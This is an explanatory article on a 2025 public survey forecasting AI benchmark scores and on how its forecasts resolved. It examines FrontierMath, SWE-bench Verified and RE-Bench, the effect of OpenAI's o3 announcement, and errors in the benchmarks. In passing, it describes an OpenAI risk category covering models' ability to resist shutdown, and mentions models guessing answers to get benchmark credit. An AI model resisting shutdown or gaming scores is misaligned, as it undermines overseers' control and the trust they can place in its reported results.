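# Public surveys forecasting year-end AI benchmark scores: what they predicted and how they scored

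## The 2025 survey: who ran it, what it asked and who answered

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and the best score on a popular one tends to rise as companies release new models. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran an online survey in which anyone could forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, along with a few indicators of AI's risks, revenue and public profile. The survey drew 421 respondents. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the answers with the organisers after 2025 ended and found that the median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The median was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, about 13 points too low on OSWorld and about 20 points too low on Cybench. Respondents also expected only about half the revenue that three leading AI companies had reached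 by the end of the year.

### Why the organisers wanted numbers

In late 2024, people who follow AI were arguing over whether scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, was "hitting a wall". Scaling had reliably produced better models for years, and a wall would mean that further spending on it no longer did. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives this argument as the reason for the survey, along with a related one over how soon artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) would arrive. Such arguments can go on for years without being settled, because a claim like "progress is slowing" fits many possible futures. On the survey's front page, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the organisers therefore invited people to pre-register their expectations by committing to numbers before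 the outcome was known.

The questions only partly addressed the dispute. A benchmark score can rise because a company trained a bigger model, taught a model to reason for longer before answering, or built better software around it, and the organisers counted all of these alike. Rising scores in 2025 would be evidence against a general stall, but much weaker evidence on whether bigger training runs alone were still worth the money.

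Adam Binksmith directs AI Digest, which publishes visual explainers and demonstrations of what current models can do. AI Digest is a project of Sage, an American charity that builds tools for thinking about the future. Binksmith's two co-organisers, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, are researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Epoch AI sees that outlook in the survey's choice of topics, which seems right. The benchmarks test machine-learning engineering, programming, hacking, operating a computer and hard mathematics, which are skills you would watch if you expected AI to start building AI, and none of them covers translation, medicine or robots.

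### Earlier forecasts with dates on them

The forecasters in the best-known earlier survey did badly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool per question. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The two benchmarks that matter most here are MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams running from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the crowd expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, and the crowd had given scores that high very little probability. The MATH result came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so the crowd would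 have looked far more accurate had the deadline been one day earlier. On a test of image recognition under deliberate interference, scores were somewhat below the forecast. Steinhardt himself had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts aggressive. Lifland, later one of the organisers of the 2025 survey, had also made forecasts, and judged afterwards that even with a more flexible entry form the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile.

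Forecasts did better a year later. The MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023, and Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, found that this fell at the 41st percentile of a forecast he had registered the previous summer, close to the middle. He ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about level with himself, followed by a panel of AI experts, then "superforecasters" (generalists with strong track records), and finally Hypermind. Part of that ranking is uncertain because, as he explained, the panels had forecast 2024 and not 2023, so he judged them against newer forecasts instead of results. Metaculus also ran a broader set of dated AI questions, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023, according to an analysis on the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's site.

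There seems to be no comparable scored survey for the end of 2024. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's post announcing the follow-up survey, mentions only one earlier round, the 2025 survey.

### Eleven questions

The 2025 survey had eleven forecasting questions, all optional. Five were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models are, one about revenue and one about public concern. Respondents entered an email address to begin, and the site saved each answer as they gave it. Forecasts were private by default. The organisers planned a public leaderboard of good forecasters, which would list them under random identifiers unless they chose to show their names.

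For most questions the respondent gave a central estimate and could add two optional things, a range and a written rationale. Epoch AI counted the answers to the seven questions that asked for a number:

| Question | What the respondent forecast for the end of 2025 | Answers | Valid ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Best score on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems | 380 | 149 |
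| SWE-bench Verified | Best share of 500 real software issues fixed | 378 | 146 |
| Cybench | Best share of 40 hacking-competition tasks solved | 345 | 130 |
| OSWorld | Best share of everyday desktop-computer tasks completed | 352 | 127 |
| FrontierMath | Best share of several hundred very hard mathematics problems solved | 353 | 132 |
| Revenue | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 317 | 111 |
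| Public concern | Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 317 | 111 |

Nine in ten respondents answered the question on RE-Bench, which came first, and three in four were still answering at the end.

The four risk questions drew on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which the company rates its models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of danger. The questions covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning the ability to act and adapt without human operators and to resist being shut down. For each category, respondents gave a probability that OpenAI would report a model rated at least one level higher than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, by the end of 2025. This meant a rise from low to at least medium for cybersecurity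 and autonomy, and from medium to at least high for CBRN and persuasion. The questions used "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before OpenAI added any safeguards. (The organisers' write-up of May 2025 swaps o1-preview's ratings for cybersecurity and CBRN, but the thresholds in their questions only make sense with Epoch AI's version.) Respondents were therefore forecasting what OpenAI would announce about its models rather than what the models could do.

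The revenue question used annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Binksmith and colleagues left out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because outsiders can't cleanly separate those companies' AI income from their other income. They included xAI despite its small sales because it had reportedly been the first to build a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and might become a serious competitor. They measured public concern using Gallup's monthly poll, in which Americans name the most important problem facing the country. In late 2024, fewer than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers and technology.

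Each question came with background notes that gave sample tasks, human performance where anyone had measured it, and a starting score, which was the best result the organisers knew of. The starting score mattered a good deal because many people forecast by extending a line from it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who took the survey on 13 December 2024, described on her blog Planned Obsolescence how she forecast revenue. She first blamed her large error on having misread "annualized" as the year's total, then realised that the misreading could hardly have mattered, since she must have multiplied the figure in the notes by a growth rate she found plausible. With that method, any error in the starting figure carries over into the forecast. The notes put the three companies' combined revenue at about $4.7 billion, but this was out of date because the OpenAI part dated from August.

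### Which AI systems counted

The same model can score very differently on a benchmark depending on how many tries it gets, how long it may run before answering and what software surrounds it. The organisers therefore needed rules on which results could count as the best score. The prediction-market site Manifold, which hosted copies of the questions for trading, reproduced these rules alongside each copy, as in *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 RE-Bench tasks*.

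The survey counted any AI system that worked within realistic deployment constraints and had no systematic privilege that the human comparison group lacked, such as internet access. The system could use tools and a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code, use tools and see results. The computing power it used on a task could not cost more than the wages of a human who did the same task equally well. If a model had seen the test problems in training and that had substantially raised its score, the organisers could adjust or discard the score.

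RE-Bench shows how the cost condition worked. When the survey opened, the best result came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem. An automatic scorer then picked the best attempt. This approach scored 0.61, on a scale where 1.0 is the score of an expert's reference solution, for about $1,300. The median human engineer scored 0.66 in eight hours, for about $1,500. Binksmith and colleagues ruled that Claude's result met the criteria.

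Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 allows only one attempt. Whether pass@k was allowed on a benchmark always depended on how people do the same kind of work. It was allowed on RE-Bench because engineers working on it can see their score as they go and try again. The rules in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* did not count multiple graded attempts, because a mathematician normally has to commit to one answer. Multiple graded attempts also did not count on SWE-bench Verified, because a programmer fixing a bug at work can't see the hidden tests that decide whether the fix is right.

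Applying this sensible principle takes guesswork, because it means comparing the cost of the AI run with what a human of equal skill would have charged, and companies often publish neither figure. When OpenAI reported a FrontierMath result for its new model o3 partway through the survey, the organisers could only list it as unconfirmed, with a starting score that they called their best guess.

The rules also did not specify whose measurement to trust. Traders on Manifold disagreed about this in the comments after OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath using its in-house setup, which one trader put at more than double Epoch AI's measurement of the same model. He argued that a score obtained under private conditions is meaningless next to scores obtained under standard ones, and that AI companies have every incentive to make themselves look good. Another trader replied that the question was about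 AI systems, that a company's scaffold is part of its system, and that the figure should stand unless OpenAI had used the correct answers. The reply looks right under the wording of the rules, to the extent that the cost limit was also met. The first trader's complaint still matters for measuring progress, because the difference between a starting score from one setup and a final score from another may partly reflect the change in setup.

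### From 421 answers to one number, and then a ruling

Almost everything written about the survey's accuracy concerns the median forecast, which is the middle value when all respondents' central estimates are put in order. The AI Futures Project did not weight respondents by track record or discard eccentric answers. A median hardly needs such adjustments, because extreme answers have little effect on it. A handful of people forecast that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the top problem, but the median was 2%, and it would still have been 2% if they had forecast 50%. The median does not show how widely respondents disagreed. Because every question was optional, each median also comes from a slightly different group of people.

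The optional range was an 80% credible interval, meaning the forecaster thought it had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If forecasters judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of their ranges should contain the answer. Forecasters were overconfident and their ranges too narrow if far fewer do, while the ranges could have been narrower if nearly all do. Only 35% to 39% of those who answered a given question gave a valid range, so any findings about overconfidence apply only to the minority who made the extra effort.

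Forecasts are judged against a resolution, the organisers' ruling on the true answer after the year ended. A forecast is an underprediction if it is below the resolved score and an overprediction if it is above it. Lifland oversaw the rulings and chose the scoring method, so he committed to keeping his own name off the leaderboard. Other staff of the AI Futures Project took part under their names. This arrangement leaves little room for bias on benchmarks with a public record of scores, since anyone can check the ruling.

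Resolving the questions about risk ratings took more judgement than counting solved mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework on which the four questions depended. It dropped the persuasion category and redefined the CBRN category, which covers biological and chemical weapons. The organisers wrote in May that they would be unable to resolve the question on either category. By early 2026 they had resolved the CBRN question as yes but left the persuasion question unresolved. The CBRN ruling is defensible, since Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high CBRN risk.

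### Who answered

The organisers promoted the survey on X, through AI Digest's monthly newsletter and through their own networks. Several well-known people in AI forecasting and safety, including Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, posted their answers. Binksmith and colleagues suspect that some of these people's followers then took the survey.

Optional background questions give a rough picture of the respondents. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. This means about 58% of respondents had some experience but no more than five years, about 15% had more than five years, and 27% had none.

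The organisers also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI takes the definition to cover every task, apparently including physical work by robots, but Binksmith and colleagues published the question with the wording "every cognitive task". The copy on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* has the narrower wording too, so that is very probably the question people answered. The narrower definition makes the dates somewhat less surprising, though they are still early. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI's long-run impact on humanity would be extremely bad, a category that includes human extinction.

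These views are common among people who work on AI safety and much rarer elsewhere, as one would expect given where the organisers recruited. The survey can show how well people who believed in fast progress, and who cared enough to write down numbers, foresaw the following twelve months. The 421 respondents are not a sample of AI researchers or the public, so their median cannot show what "experts" or "the field" expected of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that they were more bullish about near-term AI than almost anyone else. If so, their underpredictions are more informative than their accurate forecasts, because a less bullish group would presumably have underpredicted by more.

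The accurate forecasts are harder to interpret, because forecasters who expect fast progress will do well in a fast year whether or not they understand the benchmarks. One year of results cannot separate understanding from luck. Having five benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because people who forecast high on one question tended to forecast high on most of the others, and models' scores on the benchmarks also rise and fall together. Putting the same questions to a group recruited differently would have been a useful check. The Metaculus copy of the survey might have provided one, but only three to five people forecast each question there.

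Respondents also had different information depending on when they forecast. Of the 413 people the organisers ranked, 138 forecast before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 275 afterwards.

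## FrontierMath forecasts before and after OpenAI's o3

The split between forecasts made before and after OpenAI's o3 announcement matters most for FrontierMath, because the announcement raised the best known score on the benchmark from 2% to about 25% while the survey was still open. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10% among people who answered before the announcement and about 50% among people who answered after it. The resolution was 40.7%, so the first group was far too low and the second was somewhat too high. The overall median of 40% was accurate because it combined the two groups' answers.

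### What a score of 2% meant

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI, which runs it, has kept almost all of them unpublished so that models can't find the solutions online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The problems range from heavy computation in number theory to abstract questions in algebraic geometry.

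On FrontierMath, a model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an exact symbolic expression. Software checks the answer, and no proof is required. Grading is therefore quick and leaves little room for dispute, but a model that reaches the right answer through shaky reasoning still gets full credit. The problem writers tried to limit this by choosing answers that are hard to guess. According to the survey's notes, the chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics is under 1%.

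The original benchmark had three tiers of difficulty, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Roughly a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at what Epoch AI has called research level. Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 in mid-2025, but the forecasts concern only Tiers 1–3 because the survey's organisers had already told traders on Manifold that they would resolve the question on the original set.

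When the survey opened, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared the record at 2%. Three OpenAI models scored 1%, including o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The notes also quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that in the near term, basically the only way to solve such problems without a real expert was to pair someone like a graduate student with AI and algebra software. With all five models within a point of each other, it was reasonable to expect scores to stay low for a while.

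But that stability was only across models. The benchmark was weeks old and each model had tried it once, so nobody had a trend over time to extend. The notes did report that in a small test of five attempts at each of four problems, o1-preview had found correct answers more reliably than its rivals, and the organisers expected its score to improve significantly with more trials. Manifold's first copy of the question had four answer ranges between 2% and 30% and one for everything above, which gives an idea of what scores seemed plausible at the time. Manifold later had to open a second market with finer ranges at the top.

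### The announcement and the starred 24%

On 20 December 2024, three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Ajeya Cotra had registered her forecasts a week before the announcement. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had expected too much progress on pretty much all of the five benchmarks except FrontierMath.

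The organisers now needed a new starting score. They couldn't simply write down 25%, because OpenAI hadn't published its costs and so nobody could tell whether the result met the survey's cost limit. OpenAI's chart also showed two results for o3, one of about 8% and one of about 25%, without making clear how the two runs differed. A comment on Manifold, evidently from the organisers, sets out how they got to a number. They borrowed o3's costs from ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark on which o3 had cost about $20 a task in a cheap setting and $3,500 in an expensive one, because an Epoch AI employee had indicated on Twitter that spending on FrontierMath was of a similar order. For the human side they guessed how long a graduate student would need. This gave them a cost per problem at each of the two scores:

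| | Cost per problem at a score of 8% | Cost per problem at a score of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $200 | $1,000 |
| o3, first guess | $20 | $10,000 |
| o3, revised guess | $7 | $1,200 |

Next they assumed that each extra percentage point multiplies the cost by a constant factor, and looked for the score at which o3 and the human would cost the same. o3's result counts only below that score, where it is cheaper than the human. Using the first guess, the organisers initially put the score at about 16%. They then decided that the Epoch AI employee had probably meant the total cost, not the cost per problem. The ARC-AGI total of $350,000, spread over roughly 300 problems, comes to about $1,200 each, which raises the score to 24%.

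The survey's starred figure of 24% was therefore OpenAI's own 25%, reduced by one point because the result was slightly too expensive. It could easily have been much lower. One trader guessed that o3's admissible result was between 5% and 10%, and the organisers raised their figure from 16% to 24% based on how they read a single tweet. They reasonably described their first version as low confidence, but later respondents saw 24%.

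Epoch AI's tests of o3 later gave a lower result, with a highest score of about 18.7%. This doesn't show that OpenAI made up its figure. OpenAI announced o3 months before releasing it, so the two organisations may have tested slightly different models, and small differences in setup can change a score by several points. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual limit on how much text the model could process per problem, and 29% with a limit ten times as high. Such differences are a problem for the survey because its starting score came from OpenAI's setup and its resolution of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores.

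### How 10% and 50% became 40%

Epoch AI reported that the median forecast was "around 30%" below the result among people who responded before o3 and around 10% too high among those who responded after it. The 30% must mean percentage points. A forecast 30% smaller than the 40.7% result would be about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues reported that o3's 24% had already exceeded the early median. The early median must therefore have been about 10%, and the later one about 50% if Epoch AI also meant percentage points there.

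The typical early respondent expected the record to rise fivefold in thirteen months, from 2% to 10%. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, OpenAI had reported a score more than twice as high as that forecast.

The pooled median of 40% depends on how many people answered before and after the announcement. The AI Futures Project counted 138 before and 275 after. Those counts cover everyone on the leaderboard, and the proportions may differ a little among the 353 people who answered this question, but they are good enough for a rough calculation. If everyone who answered before the announcement forecast less than 40%, they make up the lowest third of all forecasts, and the pooled median falls about a quarter of the way up the later group's forecasts. A forecast of 40% was therefore cautious for January but very high for early December. If OpenAI had made its announcement in late November,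 the survey's median would probably have been near 50%. If it had waited until February, the median would have been near 10%, and the survey would have missed by 30 points.

The near-perfect headline figure is mostly an accident of timing, and it is weak evidence that respondents understood the benchmark. A median is useful when people err in different directions for their own reasons, because their errors cancel. Here the direction of the error varied with the date of the answer. Neither the answers submitted by 19 December nor those from January alone would have given a figure near 40%.

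The late group deserves a little more credit than its ten-point miss suggests, because the starting score it saw was 24%, higher than Epoch AI's 18.7%. Its median forecast of 50% was slightly more than double the score it saw, and the same proportional rise from 18.7% would have given about 39%. People don't all forecast by multiplying, though, and Epoch AI's own explanation is that respondents updated slightly too much on o3. The two explanations can both be true, because it is easier to read too much into a result when the reported score is on the high side.

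It's hard to blame the survey's respondents for misjudging what o3's 25% score on FrontierMath implied, because people who knew the benchmark very well made the same mistake. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025, describes the reaction of Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician and the lead developer of FrontierMath. He was shocked by the score and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI then released o3-mini, a smaller model that by OpenAI's account scored 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool. According to the essay, o3-mini was far below gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

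### How far the comparison can be trusted

The survey does not isolate the effect of the o3 announcement, because different people forecast before and after it. Those who signed up in the first three weeks may have followed the organisers more closely than those who came later, or differed from them in other ways. Besides the news about o3, the late group had a revised starting score in the survey's notes and up to a month of other people's reactions to go on. To measure the announcement's effect, the organisers would have needed the same people to forecast twice.

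Binksmith and colleagues found that late respondents were generally more bullish on RE-Bench too, although its starting score barely moved. Perhaps o3 raised people's expectations of AI in general, or perhaps the later respondents were more bullish to begin with; the medians alone aren't enough to tell which. But a difference of about 40 points on FrontierMath is surely too large to attribute to recruitment, given that the organisers had just updated the starting score from 2% to 24%.

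The leaderboard provides rough evidence that the extra information helped across the survey as a whole, with forecasting late apparently an advantage but not an overwhelming one. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, came 41st of the 413 ranked respondents and 8th of the 138 who forecast before o3. Eight of the top 41 were therefore early respondents, compared with about fourteen expected if timing made no difference. His colleague Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th of the late group, so only two of the top sixteen were early respondents, compared with about five expected. One of those two was Cotra, who came third.

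### Why the score stopped near 40%

The score rose about 16 points over the following year, which looks modest after a jump of more than 20 points in one month. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review of the survey had expected a larger rise. In May 2025 the analyst predicted that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. The analyst reasoned that undergraduate and graduate problems make up three-quarters of the benchmark, so a model that could do most graduate-level work should score near 75%. Simulations based on the little data available also suggested high scores.

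The analyst later named two mistakes. One was giving too much weight to o3, as the late respondents also did. The other was trusting the tiers, which turned out not to separate the problems models can solve from those they can't. Models can sometimes "cheese" a problem by guessing the answer from an informal argument without doing the intended work. This explains why a problem's tier is a poor guide to whether a model will solve it, but not why scores came in low, because cheesing can only raise a score.

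Repeated runs help show what limited the models. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run, then the best result Epoch AI had seen, and 46% in at least one of the 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then drew ten problems that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

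Epoch AI also pooled all its runs of every model, more than a hundred in total. Together they had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. To score 75% by December, a single model would have had to solve far more problems in one run than all these runs had solved combined. A score just over 50% was conceivable, but one model would have had to reliably solve nearly nine in ten of the problems that any model had ever solved. The actual result, 40.7%, is equivalent to about seven in ten. Models could have reached it just by solving those problems more reliably, although the score doesn't show whether that is how they did it.

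These runs also show how much the survey's rules mattered. If the organisers had allowed pass@k on FrontierMath, GPT-5 with 32 attempts per problem would already have scored above 40.7% in October.

The record-setting model was very probably OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the evidence is thin. The news site Aigazine reported that two versions of GPT-5.2 had scored above 40% on Tiers 1–3. Solving 118 of the 290 private problems in those tiers gives a score of 40.7%.

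Like the survey's two groups, forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus missed in opposite directions. At one point before the question closed, Manifold traders leaned too low, giving a 57% chance to a final score below 35%. Fifteen forecasters on a Metaculus version of the question leaned too high, with a median of 65.7% and half of their probability between 52% and 78.5%. Both snapshots are undated, so neither group can be fairly ranked against the survey.

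### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI has held back the other 53 solutions to check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems whose answers the company knows.

Later checks don't support the suspicion that OpenAI trained on the problems or their solutions, at least for later models. Such training would make o3's 25% worthless as a measure of mathematical ability. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back ones, a difference that Epoch AI found was not statistically significant. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI has and 55% of the ones the company had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports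 a similar result for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others.

This is mildly reassuring, but the original tiers have only 53 held-back problems, so these tests could easily miss a moderate advantage. None of them involved the version of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The problem set was also unfinished at that point. The reference site systems-analysis.ru dates the completion of the 300 original problems, including the public ones, to 28 February 2025, five weeks after the survey closed. The same date appears in the name of a set of public problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The starting and final scores therefore come from somewhat different sets of problems.

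Access to the problems could have mattered even without outright cheating. A company that holds them can run its model on them privately, try different setups and choose which result to announce. Other companies couldn't do this with FrontierMath, and nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the December test before the survey closed. Late respondents had to trust OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a high score, for the most important number in the notes. The gap of five or six points between that number and Epoch AI's later measurement is a reasonable guess at how much accuracy they lost by relying on it, though differences between the two versions of o3 may explain some of the gap.

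### The corrected benchmark of 2026

FrontierMath also turned out to contain far more errors than Epoch AI had first estimated. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of a fatal ambiguity in the question or a mistake in the stored answer or the checking program. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and said it believed most of the flags were valid.

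Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed five, leaving 295. Of the fifty problems in Tier 4, it corrected twelve and removed seven.

These errors are relevant to why scores stopped near 40% in 2025, because a model that solves a faulty problem correctly may get no credit for it. Epoch AI found that several models had correctly answered one public problem as it was misprinted. If a third of the original problems were unanswerable in this way and GPT-5.2 got no credit on any of them, its 40.7% would amount to about 61% of the sound problems. This estimate is generous, since many faults were probably less serious, but scores did rise across the board on the corrected version, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath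 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. The Epoch AI analyst who forecast more than 50% and the respondents who answered after o3 may have been right about the models' mathematical ability and missed only because of errors in the benchmark.

The errors don't change the resolution, because people were forecasting the score on the benchmark as it stood, and the organisers closed the question months before the corrections came out. But the errors make it even harder to treat the closeness of 40% and 40.7% as a sign that forecasters understood AI's mathematical ability, since hardly anyone forecasting in the winter of 2024 can have allowed for errors on this scale.

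Epoch AI has rescored only some notable models on the corrected version, and it is unclear whether they include GPT-5.2. The record for Tiers 1–3 on the old version had passed the survey's result before the corrections. Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-5.4 Pro combine to about 50% of the 290 private problems, roughly the score that late respondents expected by the end of 2025.

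## Coding and machine-learning research in 2025: SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench

SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents expected 88% and the resolution was 80.9%. OpenAI later judged at least 82 of the 500 problems faulty, so the miss is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, they expected 1.1 and the resolution was 1.13. That resolution rests on one model's results on five of the seven tasks, which makes the close match weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems.

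### Fixing a bug without seeing the tests

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or request for a change, on the code-sharing website GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before anyone addressed the issue, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. Software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and check whether the patch fixes the issue, while tests in the second group pass on the old code and check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

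OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, many of whose problems were vague or had unfair tests. It hired developers to review 1,699 problems, with three people reviewing each, and kept 500 problems. These come from twelve open-source Python projects, and nearly half come from one, the web framework Django.

Most of the problems are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an engineer familiar with the code to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the problems and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three problems were estimated to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix six of the issues, and four that the reviewers had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and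 84 minutes. Even so, a forecast of 88% concerned short, clearly described repairs to well-known projects, which are only part of a software engineer's job.

### From 55% to 80.9%

The starting score was 55% when the survey opened, held by a coding agent from Amazon. The record then rose as follows:

| Date | Best score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2024 | 55% | Starting score |
| December 2024 | 62% | Counted by the organisers |
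| 20 December 2024 | 71.7% | Announced for o3, not counted |
| Early May 2025 | 70% | Counted by the organisers |
| Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| End of 2025 | 80.9% | Resolution |

Some of this rise came from better scaffolds. Brand and Denain give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 62.3% with a standard setup and 70.2% with a custom one. The survey's rules allowed custom setups, so the record could rise by about eight points without anyone training a new model.

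The rise also slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an improvement of six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the six months to February 2026. The counted record had risen seven points in December 2024 alone.

### Whether o3's 71.7% was the best of five

How much respondents misjudged the pace of progress on SWE-bench Verified depends partly on the starting score. Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the starting score for people who forecast after OpenAI announced o3. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that they didn't count that score because it was pass@5, the best of five attempts.

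A model's pass@5 score can be much higher than its pass@1 score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If its chance is 50% on each attempt, five attempts raise it to about 97%. Extra attempts make no difference on problems that the model always or never solves, so the overall gain depends on how many problems lie in between.

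Extra attempts help in practice only if you can tell which patch is right. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each wrote one patch for every problem in SWE-bench Verified. On average, each model solved 76.1% of the problems, and at least one of the three patches passed the tests on 84.4%. When another AI model had to choose a patch without access to the hidden tests, the score was 78.2%, so about three-quarters of the gain from having three patches was lost. This supports the organisers' decision to insist on pass@1 here.

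It is less clear whether o3's score really was pass@5. According to OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an early version of o3 had five tries "to generate a candidate patch", and OpenAI marked the problem wrong if all five failed. This could mean that OpenAI ran the hidden tests on up to five patches and accepted any that passed. It could also mean that o3 had five chances to produce a patch in a usable form and OpenAI graded only that patch, which would make the score ordinary pass@1.

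Retries for unusable patches seem the likelier meaning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives pass@1 as the company's main measure on SWE-bench Verified, because the model doesn't have the tests. It also says errors significantly affected results with Agentless, an older scaffold, which would be a good reason to allow retries. However, OpenAI had released o3 by the time the organisers wrote their May update, and the best score they could count was still only 70%. The December run therefore had some advantage, whether from the retries, the version of the model or the computing power.

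The ruling against counting o3's 71.7% did not affect the resolution, since the year-end record of 80.9% was well above it, but it makes progress in 2025 look faster. The record rose 19 points from the counted 62%, compared with only nine from o3's score. A late respondent who started from 71.7% and forecast 88% was expecting a gain of 16 points. The same gain from 62% would have given 78%, slightly below the actual result. The choice of baseline can't explain the whole overprediction, because many respondents were estimating how soon models would reach the top of the scale rather than adding points to a starting score.

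### Why respondents expected almost 90%

Epoch AI read the written rationales and found several arguments for high forecasts. Some respondents thought that bug fixing was especially suited to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that AI companies especially cared about this benchmark. Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model, and some people's jobs consisted of raising the score. Some respondents also argued that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the maximum. The record, o3's 72%, appeared to be on the steep part, so these respondents forecast close to 90%, where they expected scores to level off.

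Some respondents with lower forecasts had started from Amazon's 55%. Epoch AI suspects that they answered before the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks into the survey. Their forecasts would have lowered the median, so without them the survey would probably have been further off.

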